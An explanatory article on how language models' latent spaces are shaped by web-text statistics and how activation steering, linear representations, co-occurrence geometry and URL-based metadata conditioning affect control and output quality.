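# Steering a language model within its latent space: what the geometry learned from web text implies for control and output quality

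## What the latent space is and how a user moves a model within it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. To write, it picks a piece, adds it to the passage and predicts again. The model converts the passage into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes its prediction from them. Each vector marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and the space that holds the model's internal vectors is called its latent space. Training on web text determines where a passage lands in that space, and therefore what the model is likely to write next.

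People who use a model usually want its output to have particular qualities, such as being more formal, less insulting, or right about chemistry. Steering is any deliberate attempt to get those qualities at the time of use, whether by wording the prompt or by doing arithmetic on the model's vectors. How well it works depends on how training arranged the latent space, and results have been mixed. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) see clear structure in these spaces but describe the methods that exploit it as often brittle.

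### From text to a probability for every word

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The" is one token, while a rare word may take three or four. The model stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for each token in the text.

At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in a passage about rivers and a passage about loans. The model then passes it through dozens of layers, which adjust it to fit the context. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to that vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which carries information over from earlier tokens, so "river" a few words back can change the vector for "bank". The rest comes from simple units called neurons, which work on one token's vector at a time. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. In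 GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in many steering experiments, an activation has 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer, the model compares the final token's activation with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The score is high when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

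P(token y) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ exp(h · u_y′)

Here h is the last activation, u_y is the output vector of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the output distribution.

For example, a model with a two-dimensional latent space and a three-word vocabulary might have the activation (2, 1) and the output vectors (1, 0) for "good", (−1, 0) for "bad" and (0, 1) for "Paris". The dot products of the activation with these vectors are 2, −2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 0.14 and 2.72, which add up to 10.24. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.72 for "good", 0.01 for "bad" and 0.27 for "Paris".

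All of this holds for two different kinds of model, base models and assistants. A base model has only learned to predict text. When given a question, it may well answer, or it may write five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. The assistant still predicts one token at a time, but its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) have changed, so the same passage can map to a different point in the latent space.

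It is not yet known how much of the original arrangement survives fine-tuning, but there is some evidence that a lot does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Their test models had learned hidden triggers and other planted misbehaviour, so the result may not fully apply to a commercial assistant.

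### Changing the text and changing the activations

Users usually move a model within its latent space by changing the input text. An instruction such as "write like a lawyer" adds tokens without changing the model's parameters. Attention carries information from those tokens into later ones, which shifts the activations. Training determines what shift the words produce, so users can't set it numerically through the prompt and find better wording mostly by trial and error.

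The other way is to edit the activations directly, which requires access to the model's internals and so is open mainly to developers and people who run a model on their own machines. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe a simple method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. They then multiplied the vector by a chosen coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model read a new prompt. When the prompt was "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult without the vector and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added.

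Prompting is easier than adding vectors to a model's activations, but adding vectors may produce text that no prompt can. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose the training text contains eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but nobody who is both eloquent and mathematical. A good predictor of that text gives eloquent mathematics a low probability, and perhaps no prompt will elicit it, even though the model has the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. Adding vectors might activate both at once. This is a conjecture, and the method also carries a risk, because an edit that can produce activations that no text would produce can also produce ones that the later layers were never trained on.

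### Concepts as directions

Steering with "Love" minus "Hate" relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts are directions in activation space. The idea goes back to older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) made the name popular. Chris Olah, a co-author, later decided that the paper's definition had combined two separate claims, and restated the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

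The restated hypothesis has two parts. The first is composition as addition: when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling: a concept that is more strongly present contributes a longer vector in the same direction. A formal passage about a wedding would then have an activation of the form

h = a · v_formal + b · v_wedding + (everything else)

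with a and b for how formal and how wedding-heavy the text is. Steering needs both parts. Addition is what would let someone put in weddings without touching formality, and scaling is what would make the coefficient in the "Love" minus "Hate" recipe behave like a dial. Olah dropped the older requirement that every concept be a single line, which leaves room for curved arrangements such as days of the week in a circle.

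*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all the features a network uses are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, and the weak one is almost impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out that others are linear. The survey proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, one location inside the model, one feature and one set of test data, instead of asking whether it is true in general. That seems right, though most steering work has not met this standard.

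Web text also mentions far more concepts than a model has dimensions. GPT-2-XL, for example, has 1,600 dimensions. Olah reported that Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from one of its Claude models, and that these included some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not the city's small coffee shops, even though the model could answer questions about them.

Most concepts would not fit in the latent space if each needed an axis at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis proposes that concepts get directions that are only nearly at right angles, so they overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in very small networks. When a network had two dimensions to store five features, it kept only the two most important if all the features were present most of the time, but squeezed in extra ones if each was usually absent. This overlap causes interference,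 because a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. Rare concepts interfere less because they seldom appear together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a model needs to represent m concepts when at most k of them are present in any one passage. If later computation may use any method to recover the concepts, about k · log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If each concept must be readable with a single dot product, the requirement grows to roughly k² · log m. In that case, squaring the total number of concepts only doubles the dimensions needed, but doubling the number present at once takes about four times as many.

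Their analysis also distinguishes the vector that writes a concept into the activation from the vector that reads it back out, though people tend to treat them as one. To read "cat" cleanly, its reading vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vector for "happy", but the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" can be quite close together. So training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, finds a good direction for reading that may not be a good direction to push along. Lee and colleagues add that the model may not use a readable property at all when it produces its output.

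Some researchers doubt that superposition explains how networks are built. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire re-examines the image network that supplied much of the early evidence for it, and blames the network's jumbled neurons on faults in its architecture and on weak analysis tools. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons are in superposition, but does expect superposition in the running sum of vectors that the layers pass along. Steering vectors are added to that sum, so steering still has to account for superposition.

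### A push that helps the wrong word

The obvious way to push the three-word model away from "good" is to add a vector that points from "good" towards "bad". The table gives the output distribution after adding such vectors of increasing length to the activation (2, 1).

| Vector added | "good" | "bad" | "Paris" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
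| (−2, 0) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| (−3, 0) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (−4, 0) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Adding (−2, 0) lowers the probability of "good" to 0.21, as intended. "Bad" rises from 0.01 to 0.21, a sixteenfold increase, but "Paris" has the largest absolute gain, from 0.27 to 0.58. The score for "Paris" stays at 1 in every row because the push has no component along its axis. Its probability still rises because softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so when the score for "good" drops, most of the probability it loses goes to words whose scores are still relatively high. "Bad" becomes the most likely word only when the push is doubled, which also returns "Paris" to 0.27.

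The same thing happens in real models. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from plain verbs towards third-person forms. They gave it a sentence that broke off after "build and" and tried to move probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Partway through the steering, a good deal of the probability went to "to" instead.

Their remedy is to take the step in the space of average output vectors. Each activation gives one such average, with each output vector weighted by its probability. In the toy model the average starts at about (0.71, 0.27), and its second entry is the probability of "Paris". Lowering only the first entry makes "good" and "bad" equal at about 0.37 each and leaves "Paris" at 0.27. The activation that gives this new average is roughly (0, −0.3), so the edit has to move away from "Paris" in activation space to keep its probability unchanged.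 Park and colleagues prove that their method disturbs unrelated outputs as little as possible if the probe captures the concept, and in their experiments it beat simple addition.

### A different space at each layer

Unlike the toy example, which has one activation, a real model has one per token per layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes latent space as implicit in each layer, so "the" latent space is shorthand for many spaces. Layers 6 and 40 of GPT-2-XL both have 1,600 dimensions, but a given direction does not necessarily mean the same thing in both.

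How much a direction's meaning changes between layers is in dispute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from layer to layer. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Both findings could hold if the layers share much of a common vocabulary but build the concept a person cares about from different parts of it at different depths, though this is a guess.

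How well a vector steers the model depends on the layer where it is added. Turner and colleagues tried a "weddings" vector at one layer of GPT-2-XL at a time. It worked from the first layer, grew stronger up to layer 6 and then weakened. At the best layer, more than 90% of the outputs mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the vector. The softmax formula and the main proofs that concepts should be linear apply directly only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that experiments nonetheless tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why. An edit in the middle of the network passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, so the arithmetic of the three-word table no longer predicts the result.

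### Predictability and output quality

Steering is predictable to the extent that the user can say beforehand what will change and by how much. This depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the output matches the amount requested. The three-word model is poorly calibrated even though every number in it is known. Four equal steps lower "good" by 0.25, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.05. Predictability also depends on off-target effects, which are changes the user didn't request, like the rise of "Paris".

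Output quality covers fluency, accuracy and variety, and steering can improve one while damaging another. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model gives high probability to each token of the text. This measure is crude because dull, repetitive text also scores well. In one test, Turner and colleagues used a steering vector to make Meta's OPT model less toxic. The toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8, so the text became less fluent. On the newer LLaMA-3, both changes were much smaller, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

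Text is accurate if what it says is true, and fluent text can be entirely false. To check that steering had not erased the model's knowledge, the same researchers had the steered model complete nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences, and it did about as well as it had without steering.

Variety is how much the outputs differ when the model answers the same prompt many times, and it depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across possible outputs. Doubling the toy activation from (2, 1) to (4, 2) keeps the three words in the same order but raises the probability of "good" from 0.72 to 0.88, so the outputs vary less. Lower variety may be welcome for a question with one right answer, but it is a drawback when a user asks for ten story ideas.

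## How the statistics of web text arrange months and facts

In text, "December" appears near "ski" more often than "August" does, and a model can use such patterns to predict text. For very simple models, researchers can derive the geometry from counts of how often words appear together. Large language models are harder to analyse, but several of the same shapes appear in them.

### Words with similar neighbours

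Word vectors are very simple models that represent a word with the same vector in every passage. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The popular program word2vec goes through a text and, for each pair of words that appear close together, adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product. For every real pair, it also draws k random pairs and lowers their dot products. "Tea" and "coffee" end up with similar vectors because training pulls both towards the vectors for "cup" and "drink".

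Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where the raising and lowering balance. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of a word w and a neighbour c settles at

w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

P(w, c) is how often w and c occur together, and P(w) and P(c) are how often each occurs overall. The first logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero when two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and about 1.39 when they occur together four times as often as that.

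The vectors are therefore a compressed version of a huge table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Factorising the table means finding two much smaller tables whose product approximates it. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 terms, so the full table has about 36 billion cells. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the two smaller tables hold about 1% as many values, so they can't match every cell. Word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

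### Why "king" and "queen" line up

Since the table holds logarithms, subtracting one word's vector from another's compares how often other words occur near each. Stanford NLP, the group behind a similar method called GloVe, explains this with "ice" and "steam". According to the figures on a University of Illinois lecture slide, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water" is related to both words and "fashion" to neither, so their ratios are close to 1. The logarithms of these four ratios are about 2.2, −2.5, 0.3 and 0, so "ice" minus "steam" is a direction that mostly separates solid from gas.

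Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced the king and queen analogy in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They trained small neural networks to predict words in 320 million words of broadcast news, then tested the resulting word vectors on 8,000 grammar questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" To answer this one, they subtracted the vector for "good" from the vector for "better", added the vector for "rough", and took the word with the nearest vector. The best vectors answered almost 40% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get a fraction of a percent. These vectors answered 62% of the verb questions correctly but only 24% of the adjective questions.

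Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the pattern by treating a word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. They assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently. Independent effects multiply the probabilities, so they add up in the logarithms. Suppose the neighbour "throne" scores 2 with royal words and −1 with others, and the neighbour "beard" scores 1 with male words and −1 with female ones. The rows of the table are then:

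| Word | "throne" | "beard" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| king | 2 | 1 |
| man | −1 | 1 |
| woman | −1 | −1 |
| queen | 2 | −1 |

King minus man plus woman gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 in the first column and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the second. These two values are the row for "queen". The same cancellation happens in every column, however many neighbours there are.

Real language has no word for most combinations of attributes, and its co-occurrence counts are noisy. In simulations, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked very well. They also took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and removed those for word pairs in the analogies, such as "king" and "queen". Accuracy barely fell, because each word still co-occurs with thousands of others. The model does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank".

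*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) shows that adding two word vectors automatically gives less weight to the more frequent word.

### How the months come to lie on a circle

Attributes like "royal" are either present or absent, but time of year is continuous. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the explanation to such cases. They measure how strongly words i and j go together by

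M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is close to pointwise mutual information but always lies between −2 and 2. The main assumption is that M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March should be about as closely tied as June and August. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves M unchanged.

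Four months are enough to show the consequence. The counts below are invented. Suppose chance alone would put each pair together 900 times.

| | January | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2,700 | 1,350 | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| April | 1,350 | 2,700 | 1,350 | 1,100 |
| July | 1,100 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 1,350 |
| October | 1,350 | 1,100 | 1,350 | 2,700 |

The formula turns 2,700 into 1, 1,350 into 0.4 and 1,100 into 0.2. Compressing this table means finding patterns, with one number per month, that multiplying by the table only rescales. One such pattern is (1, 0, −1, 0), which is high in January and low in July. Multiplying it by the January row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0, so the result is the original pattern times 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), the same wave three months later, is also scaled by 0.8. A constant pattern is scaled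 by 2, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 by 0.4.

Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, scaled by the square root of its stretch:

| Month | Constant | Yearly wave | Yearly wave, three months later | Fast wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| April | 0.71 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| July | 0.71 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| October | 0.71 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

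The dot product of January and April is 0.71² − 0.32², or 0.4, which matches the table. The constant coordinate is the same for every month, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The two yearly waves are the largest of the remaining coordinates, and they place the months evenly around a circle of radius 0.63, in calendar order.

Waves appear because of the symmetry. If every month is relabelled as the next one in the table, the table stays the same. A wave that slides along the calendar is still a wave of the same frequency, so the table can stretch it but can't turn it into a different one. For all twelve months, numbered m = 1 to 12, the vector is, apart from a common factor,

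(a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …)

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the sizes are approximately

a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ is larger the more slowly it falls off. Since n is in the denominator, slower waves are always larger. The first two coordinates trace the circle, and the next one bends it into a saddle, the shape of a Pringles crisp.

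Karkada and colleagues checked this against 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The counts fitted the exponential curve well except in the cells that pair a month with itself. This doesn't matter much, because changing all those cells equally changes every stretch by the same amount and keeps the stretches in the same order. The predicted circle appeared in the word vectors and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, because years don't recur as months do. In the word vectors, this curve had kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them that those years don't follow the pattern of the years around them.

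Unlike the other months, "May" sits off the circle in the word vectors, because "may" is also a verb. When the researchers gave Gemma the bare word, it stayed out of place through all the layers. When they put "The month of the year is" in front of it, the distortion faded from layer to layer and "May" moved to its predicted position. This is some reason to expect that an unambiguous prompt gives more predictable results than an ambiguous one.

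The same approach works for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in a hierarchy of concepts, such as "tree" and "plant", co-occur more often than distant ones. From this, they prove that the leading patterns separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and later patterns separate finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

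### Deleting the counts

The months form a circle even without data from sentences that mention two of them. Karkada and colleagues set every month-with-month cell in their Wikipedia co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, then computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the co-occurrence values that had been deleted.

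Each month's place in the year can also be worked out from the seasonal words that appear with it. "Ski" goes with winter months, and "beach" and "hurricane" with summer ones. To test this, the researchers built a small table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-with-month cells blanked, and the months still formed a circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order. The reconstruction error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

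Their explanation is that time of year is a hidden variable that affects many words at once. Suppose each seasonal word is most common on a particular date and becomes less common the further the calendar is from it. Then how often two such words appear together, averaged over the year, depends only on the gap between their dates, which is the symmetry the theory needs. The waves get stronger with every additional seasonal word, whereas the deletion affects only 144 of the table's 625 million cells. The effect depends on compression, because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the blanked cells too.

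This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers changed the statistics and observed the effect on the geometry, but they did so in word vectors. Although Gemma shows the same shapes, the researchers did not retrain it on altered text. The theory also does not cover how a large model learns.

A regular shape also doesn't guarantee that the model computes with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, works out "six months after August". The model adds in base 10, as it does for ordinary numbers, and converts the sum back into a month in its late layers, even though the months lie on a circle and half a turn would give the answer. Rotating the month's vector to change the answer would therefore rely on a mechanism that the model doesn't use for the sum. The space between the points may also be unreliable.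 In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the similar circle of weekdays behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

### Facts and the number of times they appear

Months are common words that often appear near words about the seasons, while many facts appear in much less text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how the amount of text affects the geometry of facts. The study started with 25 types of factual relation and excluded one because most of its answers were "Antarctica". The 25 types included a country's largest city, a company's chief executive and a star's constellation.

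For each relation they looked for one simple rule that leads from the subject to the object:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, say "Miles Davis", at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". W is a grid of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a fixed vector. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s alter o. The real computation passes through many nonlinear layers, so such a rule may not fit. If it does, the same W and b should also take "Cat Stevens" to "guitar".

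Their main test was a kind of steering. They used the rule to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar", and counted how often such edits worked. They call this success rate causality and take a score above 0.9 to mean nearly perfect linearity.

They then counted how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. For the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data in order, they searched about two trillion tokens of the Dolma collection for some 10,000 terms. For GPT-J, an older open model, they used document counts from its training collection, the Pile. The table shows the average number of co-occurrences per relation above which average causality exceeded 0.9.

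| Model | Parameters | Training text | Co-occurrences needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | the Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | Dolma | about 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish a rule about size. The correlation between subject-object co-occurrence and causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 when counting only the subject and 0.59 when counting only the object, so it seems to matter that the two appear together. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

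The threshold did not depend on the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues tested eight versions of each OLMo model, saved at points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through, very likely had a good linear rule at that point. A relation that the training text covers well can therefore become linear before the model is highly capable overall.

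All this evidence is correlational. To show that frequency causes the linear rule, someone would have to train models on text with altered counts, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. Relations about countries did best and the star relation did worst, but this may be because countries are easier to represent, since there are few of them and their largest cities rarely change. The deletion experiment with months does provide causal evidence, though for a different kind of model and a different kind of geometry.

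### When a model knows a fact but the edit fails

A model can answer questions about a fact correctly even when the fact is hard to edit in its activations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, but edits with the linear rule succeeded only 44% of the time, a rate called causality. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in all of Dolma. For this relation, testing the model with questions would lead a user to greatly overestimate how well edits work. Gaps this large were rare in the finished model, where accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average. In some earlier versions, causality was higher than accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, it reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%.

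This suggests that the same steering technique will work more reliably on well-covered subjects than on obscure ones. Months may be especially robust because many other words are associated with the season. An obscure star probably appears near few other words that indicate its constellation, so if direct mentions are sparse, little else in the text can make up for them. This is an inference from the two studies together, and neither tested it.

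The link between frequency and regularity can also be used to estimate how often something appeared in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo's linear rules and applied it to GPT-J without using any information about the Pile, GPT-J's training data. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. This could help with models whose weights are public but whose training data is not, but individual estimates can be far off. The predictor estimated 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, when the true number was 2,817. For "Princess Diana", it estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, when the true number was 27,094.

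### Traits that no word count captures

People often want steering to make a model formal, honest or careful, and these traits are harder to capture by counting words than months or facts are. A formal letter rarely contains the word "formal", and an honest answer can use the same words as a dishonest one. Such a trait is a property of the whole passage, and sometimes of how the passage relates to the world.

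All the theories above require knowing in advance where each word belongs. Karkada and colleagues can place the months because the calendar gives their order, and Nava and Wyart take their tree from a hand-built dictionary of concepts, but no such order or dictionary exists for honesty. Even for commonsense relations, which are only a modest step from plain facts, Merullo and colleagues found that the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell from 0.82 to 0.42. One of the eight relations they tested paired "researching history" with "historian", and they point out that text can describe what historians do without using that pair of phrases.

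The seasonal words suggest how some traits could still acquire a regular geometry. Formality may work like time of year, as a hidden variable that makes "moreover" more likely and "gonna" less likely throughout a document. If it changes the likelihood of enough words, it should leave a strong pattern in the co-occurrence counts, even though nobody labelled the text as formal. Honesty is harder because it isn't clear which words it would affect. Karkada and colleagues' experiments cover only time and place, so the co-occurrence account can't yet predict whether a trait like honesty has one direction, several or none.

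## Source labels: asking for text like that of a reliable website

Careful and careless writing tend to appear on different websites, so a document's source is a rough guide to traits like honesty and care. A base model learns to continue each kind of writing in the same style. If developers put each document's web address before its text during training, a user can later begin a prompt with an address to ask for text like that site's.

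### How a label changes the prediction

In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a training set drawn from only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the passage so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

P(next | passage) = P(next | passage, Wikipedia) · P(Wikipedia | passage) + P(next | passage, Reddit) · P(Reddit | passage)

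Suppose the passage is "A goldfish can remember things for", and that the next word is "months" 80% of the time on Wikipedia and 10% of the time on Reddit. (These numbers are invented.) If the passage looks 30% likely to come from Wikipedia and 70% likely to come from Reddit, "months" gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. A few slangy sentences beforehand might cut that 30% to 5%, which would lower the probability of "months" to 0.135. A Wikipedia label that settles the source would raise it to 0.8. The label selects the answer that one source would give without adding any information about goldfish, so it can't make the model more accurate than what it learned from that source.

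Keskar, McCann and colleagues built a model on this principle in *CTRL* (2019). They put a control code, such as the name of a website or a Reddit forum, in front of each training text, so the model learned the probability of a text given its code. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, and users could choose only from the codes set before training. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes a comparison on seven topics. CTRL had a matching code for five of them, but none for military or space.

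### Junk text and stored knowledge

A label may also affect how much a model learns during training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, using artificial biographies. Each person had randomly chosen facts, such as a birth date and a university, so the researchers could calculate how many bits a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

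They then diluted the useful biographies with junk. Seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared less than once on average. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge. Showing it each useful fact 300 times reduced the shortfall to a factor of 3, and showing it each fact 1,000 times reduced it to a factor of 1.3. When the junk repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. The damage therefore seems to come from junk facts that never recur, not from the amount of junk.

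Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Nobody told the model that the token meant "useful". It probably worked because facts after the token recurred often, so storing them improved later predictions, while facts without the token almost never recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name could have the same effect in real web text.

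The useful and junk biographies were written in the same style, so style can't explain this gain. But the experiment separated useful text from useless text perfectly, while real websites mix the two.

### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model can read the domain name but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% uses plain documents, so that the model also works without labels. Without this final phase, a model averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the domain names were missing, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way.

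The table shows the average scores on the ten tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge. The prompts contained five worked examples and no address.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary training | With addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

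An ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The gains also appeared on two other collections of web text. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of one run with different data, which moved the average by about 0.1 points. Two complete runs would probably differ by more.

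The gains varied widely between tests. At 1.6 billion parameters, the score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 46.0 to 51.2. On MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, it rose only from 36.1 to 36.3, whereas the extra 80 billion tokens of ordinary text raised it to 37.1. So the addresses helped as much as the extra data on average, but probably not with academic knowledge.

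The words in the address don't seem to matter for training. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average was again 56.7. Showing the model which documents belonged together was apparently enough. But the words should matter a great deal for steering, since a user can hardly ask for a reliable site with a random string the model has never seen.

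### Writing an address before the prompt

Ordinary web addresses are made of words, so users can make up new ones that aren't in the training data. Gao and colleagues made up an address for most of the tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and didn't try alternatives to find the best one. With these addresses in front of the prompts, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

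The effect was larger when the prompt had no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Across four tests, the Fact Monster address added about 3.5 points on average, while the invented addresses added only about 0.2 when the prompt had five worked examples. The two comparisons used different addresses, but the gap suggests that an address and a set of examples give the model much the same information about what kind of text should come next.

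To measure harmful output, the researchers had the models write 4,096 short texts with no prompt beyond an optional web address, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Starting with en.wikipedia.org lowered the MeCo model's toxicity several-fold compared with an ordinary model given no address. The address also lowered the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less. This shows that the address steers output, but the test is easy because it compares Wikipedia-like text with a random sample of the web. It doesn't show what the address would do after an insulting or manipulative prompt.

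### Which labels help, and when

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the MeCo result. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the MeCo recipe scored 46.7 on average, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. Their own recipe used the full URL instead of the domain name and spread the unlabelled 10% of documents throughout training. A model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

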